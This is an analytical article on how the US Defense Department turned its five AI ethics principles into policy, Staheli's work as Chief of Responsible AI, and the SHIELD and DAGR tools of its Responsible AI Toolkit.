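# Diane Staheli on putting the US Defense Department's five AI ethics principles into practice

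## From five principles to an office charged with applying them, 2019 to June 2022

Diane Staheli specializes in AI assurance, which means establishing that an AI system works as intended and deserves its users' trust. In June 2022 Staheli became the first Chief of Responsible AI at the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which oversees data and AI across the US Department of Defense (DoD, which the current administration also calls the Department of War). DoD uses "Responsible AI" to mean designing, developing, deploying and using AI in line with the five ethical principles it adopted in February 2020, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

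By the spring of 2022, DoD had still not published a department-wide plan for applying the five principles. According to FedScoop's *Pentagon names new chief of responsible artificial intelligence*, Staheli's job was to help steer the policies, practices, standards and metrics DoD uses to buy and build trustworthy AI.

### What the principles require, and what they leave open

In July 2018 DoD asked the Defense Innovation Board, an independent advisory committee led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, to propose ethics principles for AI. The Board's *AI Principles* followed in October 2019 and proposed five principles, with twelve recommendations for putting them into effect. Over 15 months the Board had consulted more than 100 experts, collected almost 200 pages of public comments and tested the draft in a classified exercise against current intelligence about military AI. DoD adopted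 a revised text on February 21, 2020. The same five principles apply to combat and non-combat uses, including targeting aids and personnel software.

Under the "responsible" principle, a commander about to use an AI tool has to ask whether they know enough about how it behaves to answer for the decision to use it. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* keeps DoD personnel responsible for the AI they develop, deploy and use, and requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care." The Next Web, in *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020), objected that this phrase is open to many interpretations.

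In the supporting document to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, the Board tied the word "appropriate" to DoD's existing directive on autonomous weapons and repeated the defense that US diplomats gave in 2016: no single level of human judgment suits every weapon, because the right level depends on the weapon's function, the nearness of civilians, the mission and other factors. That is a good reason to keep a fixed standard out of a principle, but it does not help the officer who has to set the level for a particular system. The Board also outlined where responsibility should lie: with the people who design, buy and test a system, then with commanders during hostilities, and then with military justice and the United States as a state after the fighting ends. But according to Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020), senior officials conceded when DoD announced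 the principles that they had yet to settle "who is held responsible" between software development and fielding.

The "equitable" principle commits DoD to "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias." To take the Board's example, an engineer building a tool to pick candidates for promotion would have to ask whether the old promotion records in its training data reflect old prejudices. The Board avoided the more usual word, "fair," because DoD wants an unfair advantage in combat. It also held that not all bias is bad. In its view, a targeting system should be "appropriately biased" toward enemy combatants and away from civilians. Applying the principle therefore requires deciding which bias is unintended and how much of it is tolerable, but DoD supplied neither a measure nor a threshold. Ron Keesing, an AI executive at the contractor Leidos, complained in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon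 Urged to Do More Against Biased Artificial Intelligence* that without formal definitions of "fairness" and "bias," people in the field "talk past each other."

Under "traceable," relevant personnel must have an appropriate understanding of the technology, though how much a pilot needs to understand compared with a data scientist remains a matter of judgment. The technology's methods, data sources and documentation must also be open to audit, so an auditor who had no part in building a model should be able to find out where its training data came from. The Software Engineering Institute's *Responsible AI*, a set of training slides from a federally funded center at Carnegie Mellon University, adds blunter questions, such as which metrics the team is using and who is ultimately responsible. Both the Board and the Institute pointed to datasheets and model cards, short standard documents that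 record where a dataset or model came from, what it is for and where it fails.

"Reliable" means that an AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses and that DoD tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service. A test engineer must therefore ask which conditions the tests covered and whether the unit receiving the system will stay within them. The Board wrote that traditional testing is insufficient for systems that keep learning after deployment, partly because it is hard to say where their proper domain of use ends. It also wrote that testing every interaction among several layered AI systems "may in fact be impossible."

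Under the last principle, "governable," systems should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and it should be possible to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. The official text sets no deadline for the shutdown and does not specify who or what must be able to trigger it.

### What changed between 2019 and 2020

Some of that vagueness came in during the final edit.

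| Principle | Defense Innovation Board, October 2019 | DoD, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings" answer for "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" | "DoD personnel" answer for "development, deployment, and use" |
| Equitable | "avoid unintended bias" that would harm people | "minimize unintended bias" |
| Traceable | "technical experts" understand the system | "relevant personnel" understand it |
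| Reliable | Tests cover "safety, security, and robustness" | Tests cover "safety, security, and effectiveness" |
| Governable | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "ability to disengage or deactivate" |

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), DoD's central AI body since 2018, attributed most of the differences to lawyers. He told reporters that the final text kept "the spirit and intent" of the Board's version, according to *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* in Air Force Times. He also pointed out that "relevant personnel" covers more people than "technical experts," which matters for any system whose users are not engineers.

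The other edits mostly loosened the principles. The adopted text no longer mentions responsibility for "outcomes," and it drops the term "human beings," which would have included contractors' engineers. The off switch had been contentious before the lawyers saw it. The Board discussed requiring that DoD be able to disable every AI system completely, but decided against it because DoD already has conventional weapons that nobody can call off after a certain point, and a stricter requirement for AI could constrain the Department. It compromised on the phrase "human or automated." The "or" already allowed a purely automatic shutdown, so dropping the phrase made less difference than it might seem. The loss of the word "escalatory" from the same sentence may be more serious, since the adopted text covers escalation only as one kind of "unintended behavior." The Board worried that AI systems on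 opposing sides could interact too fast for leaders to find a diplomatic way out, and it suggested safeguards modeled on the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges.

### First attempts at application

DoD assigned the JAIC to coordinate implementation. Officials promised in February 2020 that DoD would not field AI that failed to meet the principles, but they had few specific requirements to enforce. Shanahan proposed using "non-obligatory" contract language to ask companies how they planned to comply, and told reporters, "I'm not suggesting enforcement at the beginning of it."

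Alka Patel, who held degrees in law and business and had come to the JAIC from Carnegie Mellon and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, took on the work. She began with training. In 2020, a pilot course for "Responsible AI Champions" took 15 staff from across the JAIC through nine weeks of case studies and discussion, after which, the JAIC announced, they would teach their colleagues. A department-wide subcommittee of about 50 people met monthly. The JAIC's *The AI Ethics Journey Will Hit New Heights in 2021* reports that Patel's team also wrote a model card, tried it on one JAIC effort, Project Salus, and began work on a harms analysis and procurement language. In the same article, Patel defended putting training before policy: "Understanding has to occur across the Department before we can put out policy." Her reasoning was sensible, but 15 trained people and one test case were a small start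 for an organization of DoD's size.

The push for policy came from above. In a memorandum that the Department of Defense (2021) issued on May 26, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the five principles and ordered DoD to carry them out under six "foundational tenets":

1. RAI Governance: oversight structures and clear policies, both department-wide and in each component.
2. Warfighter Trust: training, plus a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring and user feedback.
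3. AI Product and Acquisition Lifecycle: tools and guidance for managing risk from purchase onward.
4. Requirements Validation: Responsible AI as part of the formal statement of what a new system must do.
5. Responsible AI Ecosystem: cooperation with allies, industry, universities and other agencies.
6. AI Workforce: recruiting, training and keeping people who can do the work.

The principles describe properties of AI systems and duties of their users, while the tenets cover the organization around them. Hicks directed a Responsible AI Working Council to draft a strategy and implementation "Pathway" within 90 days and finish it within 150, which made the final version due in October 2021. The council had members at the rank of colonel or the civilian equivalent from the military services and more than a dozen other offices.

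The Defense Innovation Unit, a part of DoD that is separate from the Board and awards contracts for prototypes of commercial technology, had already begun its own effort in March 2020 because vendors kept asking what the principles meant for their projects. Jared Dunnmon, its technical director for AI, told Federal News Network that there was "a wide gap" between stating principles and acting on them in a given program. The Unit's Responsible AI Guidelines of November 2021 are meant to close that gap with worksheets for planning, development and deployment. Before building anything, a team must write down the task, the benchmark for success, the origin of the data, the people the system will affect and the harms it could do. After deployment, the team must keep checking whether the model's assumptions still hold. Some people who saw what that upkeep involves told Dunnmon they were not sure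 an AI system was worth it, and he replied that they might be right.

The Unit also made an early version of the argument that responsible AI saves time. In *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*, Vergun wrote that the guidelines aimed, among other things, to "accelerate programs from the outset" by clarifying goals and risks. Vergun also quoted a co-founder of Quantifind, a software company that had tried the guidelines, who saw "promise" of faster adoption because the process catches problems early that could stop a project. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* describes a more mixed experience. Eleven vendors used the worksheets that year, and each worksheet took roughly two to six hours. Several vendors first submitted answers too short to assess. One hesitated to explain how it checked for bias, for fear of giving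 away its algorithm, until the Unit promised confidentiality and asked for a description of its metrics instead of its code.

The Unit found that companies that understood Responsible AI well tended to perform better overall. It gave no figures, and with 11 vendors the likeliest explanation is that generally competent companies also handle Responsible AI well. That is useful to know when choosing a contractor, but it does not show that the worksheets speed anything up. The Unit also reported that, after delivery, DoD often lacked the people or tools to monitor a vendor's model, and that the Unit's customers rarely set money aside for monitoring. It knew of no case in which DoD personnel had been trained to audit a deployed AI system. DoD also had no systematic way to sort projects by how much review they needed, although the Board had recommended in 2019 that AI uses be classified by risk.

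These guidelines were binding only on companies working with the Unit, and Dunnmon stressed that they were "not DoD policy." To complete a worksheet, a team had to disclose and document its problems but did not have to solve them.

### The gap, the merger and the appointment

Patel left on October 1, 2021, the month the department-wide plan was due. FedScoop's *DOD's AI ethics lead Alka Patel departs* reported that the draft guidance Patel had concentrated on for 20 months was still not final. In November, a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the JAIC had moved its target to December 15, but that date passed too.

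By then DoD was reorganizing the JAIC. In December 2021 it announced a new chief digital and AI officer, whose office, the CDAO, would bring together the JAIC, the chief data officer's organization and the Defense Digital Service, a team of technologists inside the Pentagon. MeriTalk reported that the CDAO began operating in February 2022, with responsibility for DoD's strategy and policy on data, analytics and AI. The merger put Responsible AI in an office with a wider remit than the JAIC's, but it meant more months in which the staff who were supposed to finish the guidance were also changing offices. In March, Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security wrote in RSIS's *Putting Principles into Practice* (2022) that the application of Responsible AI was "still at a nascent stage" and urged DoD to keep up its momentum.

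Staheli arrived nearly nine months after Patel left. Staheli came from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research center for national security technology, after more than 11 years there. According to *Diane Staheli*, a biography from the geospatial intelligence foundation USGIF, Staheli had led a research group on AI assurance and managed programs supporting several military customers, including the JAIC. Staheli also had a master's degree in software engineering from Harvard and one in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, from Bentley University.

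That pairing suits the principles rather well. A team can meet much of "reliable" and "traceable" through engineering, with tests, logs and documentation. But an operator also has to understand a system well enough to exercise judgment over it and notice a fault soon enough to switch it off, which depends as much on the operator and the interface as on the code. Staheli's professional interests included explainable AI and human-AI interaction, which bear directly on both needs. The overdue Pathway came out in the same month as Staheli's appointment, so the new chief started with a list of assignments.

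## The 2022 implementation plan and Staheli's account of it

Deputy Secretary Hicks signed the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway in June 2022, eight months after the deadline in her memorandum. Under each of the memorandum's six tenets, DoD set a goal and listed numbered tasks, called lines of effort, with an office responsible for each. The plan has 64 lines of effort in total, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress.

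The goals are nearly as broad as the principles. The governance goal is continuous oversight that takes account of the setting in which DoD uses an AI system. The goal for warfighter trust is that operators understand the technology well enough to have justified confidence in it. The lines of effort are much narrower. It is easier to check whether the Navy has named someone to lead its Responsible AI work than whether a commander exercised "appropriate levels of judgment and care."

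Staheli defended this level of detail in CDAO's *RAI Chief Diane Staheli* (2022), an interview that the office's own public affairs staff published on December 19. Staheli said it was important to be "extremely specific in defining the actions that need to ..." to put the principles into practice and get meaningful results. The document would "enable us to make good progress," Staheli said, because it set out tasks, roles and responsibilities.

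The interview's introduction credits Staheli with having "spearheaded" the plan to publication. But Staheli could not have written much of it. On May 17, before Staheli took the job, the JAIC's chief of AI assurance, Jane Pinelis, told an Atlantic Council audience that the plan was already awaiting the deputy secretary's signature. Pinelis also said it would give organizations "very specific actions," according to Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Closing in on 'Ethical' AI Implementation* (2022). The "we" in Staheli's account must therefore include the people who drafted the plan before Staheli arrived.

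Pinelis called Responsible AI "kind of, everybody's job in the department." That is a good reason to have a detailed plan, because any one office can easily leave a shared job to the others.

### From principle to task to owner

Line of effort 1.2.4, under governance, is an inventory of DoD's AI. Auditors need it because they cannot apply the "traceable" principle to a system that is not listed. Congress had already required an inventory from the JAIC. According to Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022), the count Congress received in April 2021 left out classified projects and those funded from operations and maintenance accounts, because DoD could not yet track its AI budgets in that much detail. Those accounts pay for day-to-day running, so the count probably missed some of the software that troops and staff were already using. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*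 (2022) found that DoD also had no roadmap for completing the inventory.

In December 2022 Staheli said that the CDAO was using GameChanger, a search tool originally built for DoD's policy documents, to collect data for the task. DoD produced the roadmap later, after the White House budget office asked every agency to account for its AI. Yet the Department of Defense (2024) said in a statement on its compliance with White House rules that it was still "building an initial list of AI use cases." This may have been a separate exercise from line of effort 1.2.4, but it is odd that DoD called the list "initial" three years after the first inventory.

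The totals do not show how complete the list has become. CDAO officials told GAO that DoD had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026. In 2021, the Navy, the Air Force, the Marine Corps and the smaller defense organizations together listed about 450 projects, not counting the Army's. The lower figure does not necessarily mean that DoD uses less AI, because projects and use cases are different units. But without a reliable total, no one can calculate what share of DoD's AI has been through a Responsible AI review.

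The components, DoD's term for its military services, agencies and commands, had a simpler task. Each had to designate or hire a Responsible AI lead to support its work on the other lines of effort. This applies the "responsible" principle to the organization itself by giving outsiders a person to ask. CDAO officials told GAO that this was one of the first lines of effort finished. It was also one of the cheapest, since a component could meet it by adding the duty to an existing employee's job.

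The acquisition tasks needed more cooperation, and Staheli's team worked on them with Tradewind, the CDAO's program for buying AI. The Department of Defense's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (RAI)* (2022), a September fact sheet that lists Staheli as the contact, describes an earlier request through Tradewind for outside experts' ideas on tools and services. It also describes a search for points in the buying process where DoD could add reviews. The timing of those reviews matters because an official who wants to know where a contractor's training data came from has far more leverage before signing the contract than after.

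### A council that could recommend

The Responsible AI Working Council was supposed to coordinate this work. Hicks's 2021 memorandum gave seats to the military departments, the Joint Staff, Special Operations Command, the general counsel, the inspector general, and the offices in charge of acquisition, budgets, intelligence, policy, personnel, research, operational testing and privacy. The list was well chosen because it included most of the offices that could fund or delay an AI program. Members were to be named within 14 days, and the JAIC then had 30 days to train them using its pilot course for Responsible AI Champions.

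The council had limited powers. Besides its work on the Pathway, the Department of Defense memorandum assigned it to draft a framework for managing talent, present that framework to another council and recommend changes to how DoD buys AI. The memorandum described it as an "initial" body for "input and coordination" and left its future role to be decided in the Pathway. It did not authorize the council to order a service to finish a task, move money to that task or stop a program. The council's colonel-level members could report that their service was late but could rarely commit the service's budget.

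Staheli said the council had been "instrumental in shaping our current direction" and, now that the Pathway had "formalized the governance construct," would continue to identify "bright spots" and "pain points." This work is useful but advisory, and Staheli described the CDAO's own role in similar terms, saying it would "synchronize and coordinate."

GAO describes the same arrangement, in which the CDAO writes the guidance and the components carry out the lines of effort and find the people and resources for them. A service that considered a task unimportant could therefore comply on paper without funding it. GAO had complained in March 2022 that none of DoD's nine AI strategies and plans fully described the resources it needed, and the Pathway left that question to the components.

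There is a reasonable case for this design. The Navy knows its own systems better than a small office in the Pentagon does, and a tool for sorting sonar returns needs different tests from a tool for sorting job applications. A central office that tried to approve every AI project would soon cause the delays that opponents of ethics reviews expect. But the design needs someone senior who will intervene when a component does not act. For its first three years the CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary, and Hicks had signed the plan, so the office could at least take a complaint to a person with authority over the services. That leverage depended on the reporting line and on Hicks's interest in the subject, both of which could change.

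DoD was slow to put formal rules in place. In 2022 GAO recommended that DoD define the responsibilities that the services and other organizations have to one another when they work together on AI, and DoD agreed. The CDAO's charter followed in November 2024, more than two years after the Pathway, and according to GAO the companion directive on components' roles was still unfinished in August 2026. The Working Council had no charter, and Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of GAO's latest audit, reports that the council stopped meeting for several months from late 2024. Coordination also requires staff, and *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the CDAO had filled three of its 10 authorized Responsible AI positions by February 2026.

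### Tools and a research community

The CDAO could not give orders, but most of the projects that Staheli described in December 2022 were things it could offer to others. The team first wanted to work out which tools DoD needed and who needed them. It planned tools for Responsible AI practitioners, program managers and senior leaders as well as developers. A program manager who doesn't write code may get more from a good set of questions for the contractor than from another software package.

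The team was about to begin a study that would separate the tools specific to Responsible AI, such as those for reducing bias or explaining a model's output, from the general tools of machine-learning operations, such as software that tests and releases new code automatically. The distinction helps with budgets because a competent engineering team should have the general tools anyway, so the CDAO could concentrate on the specialized ones. Staheli hoped the study would also identify candidates for pilot programs, in which the CDAO would test whether a tool was useful in DoD's own projects.

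Staheli's target for the following year was a "minimally viable product," the software industry's term for a first version that people can use. DoD released its Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023, within that year.

Staheli also announced an academic consortium, which is part of the Pathway's "ecosystem" tenet. It was meant to encourage basic research and introduce students to DoD's problems, in the hope of building up a supply of practitioners around the country. Students introduced to these problems in 2023 might be ready to work on them some years later, but the lines of effort needed staff immediately.

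### Training by role

DoD's 2020 AI education strategy sorted people into six "archetypes" by their relation to AI. According to the September 2022 fact sheet, the JAIC had piloted courses based on these archetypes for groups including acquisition staff, generals and admirals, and data scientists. Each course had a Responsible AI component whose breadth and depth varied with the role.

In the same fact sheet, the "responsible" principle calls for DoD personnel to exercise appropriate judgment but omits the words "while remaining responsible". The omission was probably an editing mistake, but it removed the part of the principle that assigns responsibility for the system.

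Staheli wanted a Responsible AI curriculum for the whole Department. It would help set the baseline for what AI courses teach people in each role and make staff aware of the main concerns. People who wanted more could take "deeper dives" into particular topics, and some might choose Responsible AI as a career field. Having such a field matters more in the military than it might elsewhere, because officers tend to change posts every few years and win promotion within a recognized specialty. An officer who becomes good at assessing AI has little reason to keep doing it if no such specialty exists.

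Within months the CDAO was changing the basis of the training plan from archetypes to "work roles," such as data steward or AI specialist. Diana Gehlhaus, the CDAO's senior adviser for talent, explained the change on a Defense Threat Reduction Agency podcast about a year after the office opened. She said the archetypes had been good for designing courses but did not come with the data to show what talent DoD had or lacked. Each work role has a definition and a list of tasks and skills, and DoD is supposed to assign its code to individual positions. Personnel managers could then count the people in a role, compare that number with what they need, and train people to fill the gap.

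This is a better basis for a curriculum, provided that DoD codes the work roles in its personnel systems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023) found that DoD had defined the roles but had not made anyone responsible for coding them or set a deadline. DoD also could not fully identify who was in its AI workforce. In August 2024, DoD told GAO that it would code the roles by September 2026 and that it needed more money to carry out the recommendation fully. Until the roles are coded, DoD would have no reliable list of people to enroll in a course designed for each role.

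Gehlhaus also called data and AI education across DoD "piecemeal," with large differences in what each component offered. The CDAO's remedy was Digital On-Demand, an online library of MIT Horizon material about emerging technologies, which staff across DoD could use "as much or as little as they want." The CDAO publications list includes a February 2024 fact sheet on it under general data and AI education. Because the library is voluntary and covers emerging technologies in general, it cannot guarantee that a particular officer has learned when to distrust a particular model, which is closer to the aim of the "traceable" principle.

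### Finished tasks and safer systems

Shortly before the Pathway came out, Megan Lamberth wrote for RSIS that Responsible AI practices needed to be "digestible, actionable, and repeatable" across DoD's components. The plan was actionable because it gave every task an owner. Its weakness is that an office can complete a task without making any AI system safer.

One line of effort called for key performance metrics. Staheli said that these should do more than track completed tasks: "we also want to know if our work is having an impact." They should also help in "driving accountability across the Department." After a year the team would have data and lessons to analyze and would report its progress to the Responsible AI community as part of an annual milestone. Staheli added that the team was making good progress toward basing its assessments of programs on data.

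That was a sound ambition, but Staheli did not name a measure of impact, and good ones are hard to find. Listing every system would complete the inventory, but to learn whether it had any effect, the CDAO would have to know how often someone used it to find an untested system and then acted on the finding. Counting failures can mislead, because a unit that starts monitoring its AI properly will report more of them, at least at first. On accountability, Staheli mentioned no penalty in the interview for an office that falls behind. A progress report can embarrass the leaders of a late component if someone whose opinion they care about reads it.

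DoD's wider AI strategy had the same problem. In 2022, GAO recommended that DoD issue guidance with key performance indicators for its AI work. DoD promised in its November 2023 strategy that such indicators "will be established," and in its 2024 guidance it laid out a process for developing them. GAO marked the recommendation as implemented on that basis, although DoD by then had mostly a procedure for choosing measures.

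Under the Pathway, DoD had component leads, a toolkit and some general AI courses by 2024. But 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort were still incomplete in April 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's report on GAO's audit. Completing the other 35 does not show that DoD's AI is safe. When GAO asked 10 components about one AI use case each, four said that none of their use case's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten cases are too few to represent DoD as a whole, but one of the six tenets was to put Responsible AI into a system's requirements, and four years after the Pathway these four projects had not done so.

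## The toolkit and the case that responsible AI speeds delivery, 2023 to 2024

On November 14, 2023, the CDAO released the Responsible AI Toolkit, which helps project teams apply the five principles to one AI system at a time. It is a public website with a long questionnaire, a guide to scoring risk and a list of software to help with the problems a team finds. Constellation Research's biography of Staheli lists the launch as an accomplishment. The Toolkit's chief architect, Matthew Johnson, was acting Chief of Responsible AI by February 2024, the date of Johnson and Hanna's slides, *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (2024).

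According to CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary*, the office drew on the Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets, an engineering standard for ethical concerns in system design, and the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

### Who the Toolkit is for

The CDAO designed the Toolkit mainly for formal acquisition programs, in which one group states a need, another turns it into requirements, and a program manager oversees the purchase or development. Someone building a small tool alone can also use it. Each question has labels showing which roles do the work, give final approval, help, or must be consulted or informed, so a data engineer can filter out the lawyer's questions. Giving each question an approver also applies the "responsible" principle.

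The questions cover seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea to retirement, and a shorter LITE version contains the most critical items. Some questions are "gates," which a team should resolve before moving to the next stage, but each project decides what passing a gate means. CDAO's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?* describes the Toolkit as voluntary and without legal or policy authority of its own.

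Weapons developers have a stronger reason to use the Toolkit. DoD's updated directive on autonomous weapons requires them to show that they have plans for following the five principles and the Pathway, and they can use the Toolkit's records to do so. A team building personnel software under no such directive could ignore the Toolkit.

### The SHIELD assessment

The questionnaire's name, SHIELD, is an acronym for six kinds of activity. The CDAO links individual questions to principles, and most of the activities involve several principles, so the table gives the one that seems most prominent in each.

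| Step | What the team does | Main principle | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set Foundations | Identifies the relevant laws, the people affected, the limits of use and a senior owner for the risks | Responsible | Use case, applicable rules and named owner |
| Hone Operationalizations | Turns principles and concerns into measures, checks the data and asks whether AI suits the task | Equitable | Statements of concern, measures and data card |
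| Improve & Innovate | Reduces the risks and keeps the model and its users' training up to date | Equitable | Mitigations and updated statements of concern |
| Evaluate Progress | Tests the parts, the whole system and its performance in operational conditions | Reliable | Test results and updated model card |
| Log for Traceability | Sets up audits and incident reporting, and shares lessons | Traceable | Audit and incident records |
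| Detect via Continuous Monitoring | Watches for declining performance and misuse, and prepares to switch the system off | Governable | Monitoring results and revised risk assessment |

A statement of concern is a one- or two-sentence note about a risk or an opportunity, with its estimated impact and likelihood. The team updates it throughout the project. If they do this properly, an auditor can trace a concern from the first meeting to the test that resolved it.

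The most important choices come in the Hone step, where the team must replace words such as "equitable" with something measurable. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* leaves the choice of fairness measure to the project team. That makes sense, because a promotion tool and a medical tool may need different measures, but two systems can then both pass as equitable under incompatible definitions. In the same step, the team must ask whether AI would achieve anything that an ordinary tool could not, and the answer could end the project before anyone starts building.

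For particular tasks, the team can consult the list of roughly 70 tools, most of them open-source. The CDAO gives the example of a system that detects and tracks objects. Under the "governable" principle, such a system should be able to detect unintended consequences, so its developers could add software that estimates how uncertain the system is about an image or recognizes an image unlike its training data. An operator would then get a warning that the system's output may be wrong.

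According to CDAO's *RAI Tools List*, the entries are illustrations that the office does not endorse. The list may save DoD staff some searching, but they still have to get each tool through the normal software approval process.

### Scoring risk with DAGR

The CDAO wrote the Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR) for the risk assessment within SHIELD. A team looks for risks under six headings: social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability. It then addresses them in a fixed order: data, infrastructure, security, accountability, resources and the operation of the model. Data comes first because a model is unlikely to work well if its training records are wrong.

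For each risk, the team estimates the probability and consequence, then looks up the score in a grid. The probability bands are very unlikely (up to about 20%), unlikely (21–50%), likely (51–80%) and very likely (above 80%). The team must first define the four levels of consequence, from minor to extreme. In the CDAO's example, a likely event with extreme consequences scores 12. If a safeguard makes the event very unlikely, the score falls to 4. Both scores are consistent with multiplying a probability rating by a consequence rating, each on a scale from 1 to 4 (3 × 4 = 12 and 1 × 4 = 4).

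The team can accept, transfer, reduce or avoid each risk, and it then scores what remains. Decision-makers set the acceptable level. The CDAO suggests one possible standard: every remaining risk scores below 6, the total under each heading is below 30, and there is no risk of harm to people or the environment. A team that doesn't meet its thresholds should refer the decision on whether to field the system to a higher level. The CDAO stresses that DAGR's questions are not a go/no-go test.

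The scoring is too coarse to distinguish some very different risks. A 19% chance of an extreme outcome gets the same 4 as a 0.1% chance, and both are below 6. The no-harm condition might distinguish them, but hardly any system that affects people has no risk of harming them. Adding up the scores also penalizes thorough teams. A team that lists eight social risks, each scored 4, reaches 32 and fails, while a team that thought of only seven gets 28 and passes.

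DAGR also covers AI systems that depend on each other. The team estimates the strength of the dependency as a percentage, multiplies the first system's remaining risk by that percentage and adds the result to the second system's total. In the CDAO's example, a social risk total of 7 and a dependency of 30% add 2.1 points. The 30% is a matter of judgment, and a small error in one system can sometimes disable another completely.

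### An example: questions about veterans' benefits

On November 30, 2023, the Software Engineering Institute gave contractors who wanted to work with the CDAO several scenarios for practicing with the Toolkit. In one, they were bidding to build a system that automatically answers questions about veterans' benefits. They had 15 minutes to discuss what could go wrong before turning to the Toolkit's development and acquisition stage. The Institute supplied only the scenario, so the details and numbers below are illustrative.

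Suppose the system helps people leaving the military find out whether they qualify for education, housing or disability benefits. At the start, the team limits it to explaining published rules, not deciding claims. The team then writes a statement of concern: the system may tell an eligible veteran that they do not qualify, and the veteran may never apply. The program manager must approve the solution, an AI engineer must build it, and the team must consult a benefits lawyer.

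The team defines the loss of a benefit as an extreme consequence, so the DAGR score then depends on how the team defines the event. A wrong denial in any single answer may be very unlikely, which gives a score of 4. But if eligible people ask 50,000 questions a year, an error rate of 1% produces 500 wrong denials. At least one wrong denial in the year is then practically certain, and the multiplication above would give that event a score of 16.

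The team therefore needs a threshold for the error rate itself. It decides that fewer than 1% of eligible people's questions may end in a wrong denial. This limit applies separately to active-duty veterans, reservists, National Guard members and surviving spouses, because a good overall average could hide regular errors about the rules for reservists.

To test this, benefits specialists write a set of 500 questions for each group, all with the correct answer "you qualify." The team can accept at most one wrong denial per set if it wants 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 1%. Even a system that passes will mislead some people, so every negative answer also quotes the rule, gives its date and offers a human adviser.

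In the development stage of CDAO's *RAI Toolkit*, teams measure whether users' trust in a system is justified. The benefits team could show volunteers a mix of correct and deliberately wrong answers and count how many volunteers check the rule or call the adviser. If they accept every answer, the system is unsafe even though users trust it. Before release, the team and its supplier must also agree on who is responsible when something goes wrong.

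After release, the main danger is that Congress or an agency changes a rule while the system keeps giving the old answer. The team reruns the relevant tests after every change, and staff check 300 randomly chosen answers each week. If they find four wrong denials in a week, the program manager switches off the eligibility answers, sends users to the official pages and has staff contact the people who were misled. The incident goes into a shared record so other projects can learn from it.

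If the system used a language model, the team could also use the generative AI version of the Toolkit, which the CDAO launched in December 2024, according to the CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024).

### Why responsible AI might speed delivery

Although this process takes time, the CDAO argued that it would get more AI into service. It chose the name DAGR to symbolize that responsible AI is "not an impediment to warfighter effectiveness." The argument appears in the Department's texts and in remarks by Staheli's colleagues, but Staheli did not make it in the December 2022 CDAO interview.

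Part of the argument is about trust. According to the CDAO's executive summary, Responsible AI "enables warfighter trust in AI capabilities" and so brings more capability to the battlefield. Delivering a system on time doesn't help DoD if the unit that receives it doesn't use it. Johnson and Hanna add that assurance reduces operators' mental load, because people who know others have checked a system can pay more attention to the mission.

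Johnson and Hanna also wrote that Responsible AI "removes barriers to innovation and adoption through risk identification and reduction." They did not explain why finding risks should save time. The usual engineering reason is that a fault costs less to fix in a design than in a system already in use. Among people who had tried DoD's methods, the Quantifind co-founder came closest to giving this reason, in the remark about catching problems early.

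The CDAO wrote that the Toolkit's records would be useful in a project's legal reviews and in obtaining its "authority to operate," the formal permission to run software on DoD networks. If a project comes under scrutiny later, its managers can use the records to quickly show what they did about a risk and get back to work. This suggests that reviews will take less time, though the CDAO did not say how much less.

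"Assurance" was the central term in this argument, and the CDAO now also presents the Responsible AI Toolkit as the AI Assurance Toolkit. The descriptions under the two names are similar, but the newer one omits the phrase "ethical considerations," though it still mentions the ethical principles.

### Testing the argument

The argument about trust works only for systems that deserve trust. Careful testing might reveal that the benefits system gives reservists bad advice, in which case users should trust it less and DoD should release it later. A polished interface could win users' trust much faster than testing would. Responsible AI should therefore increase the use of good systems and reduce the use of bad ones, and its effect on total use depends on how many of each DoD is building.

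Whether early checks save time depends on how likely they are to find a fault. Suppose, for illustration, that an assessment takes four weeks and can catch a fault that would take two weeks to fix in the design but 20 weeks in the field. Catching it saves 18 weeks, so the assessment saves time on average if the chance of such a fault is more than 4/18, or about 22%. If the records also save two weeks of later review, that threshold falls to about 11%. For a simple tool with little to go wrong, the assessment would still delay delivery overall.

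In 2024 the Toolkit was not yet certain to save time on reviews, because that required reviewers to accept its records instead of asking for the same information on their own forms. In February, Johnson and Hanna listed reconciling the Toolkit with other required paperwork as future work. Brooks, the CDAO's lead scientist for Responsible AI tools, still listed it in August in the slides *The DoD’s Approach to Responsible AI & The Responsible AI Toolkit*. Until the CDAO did that work, a team could easily have to fill in one more set of forms.

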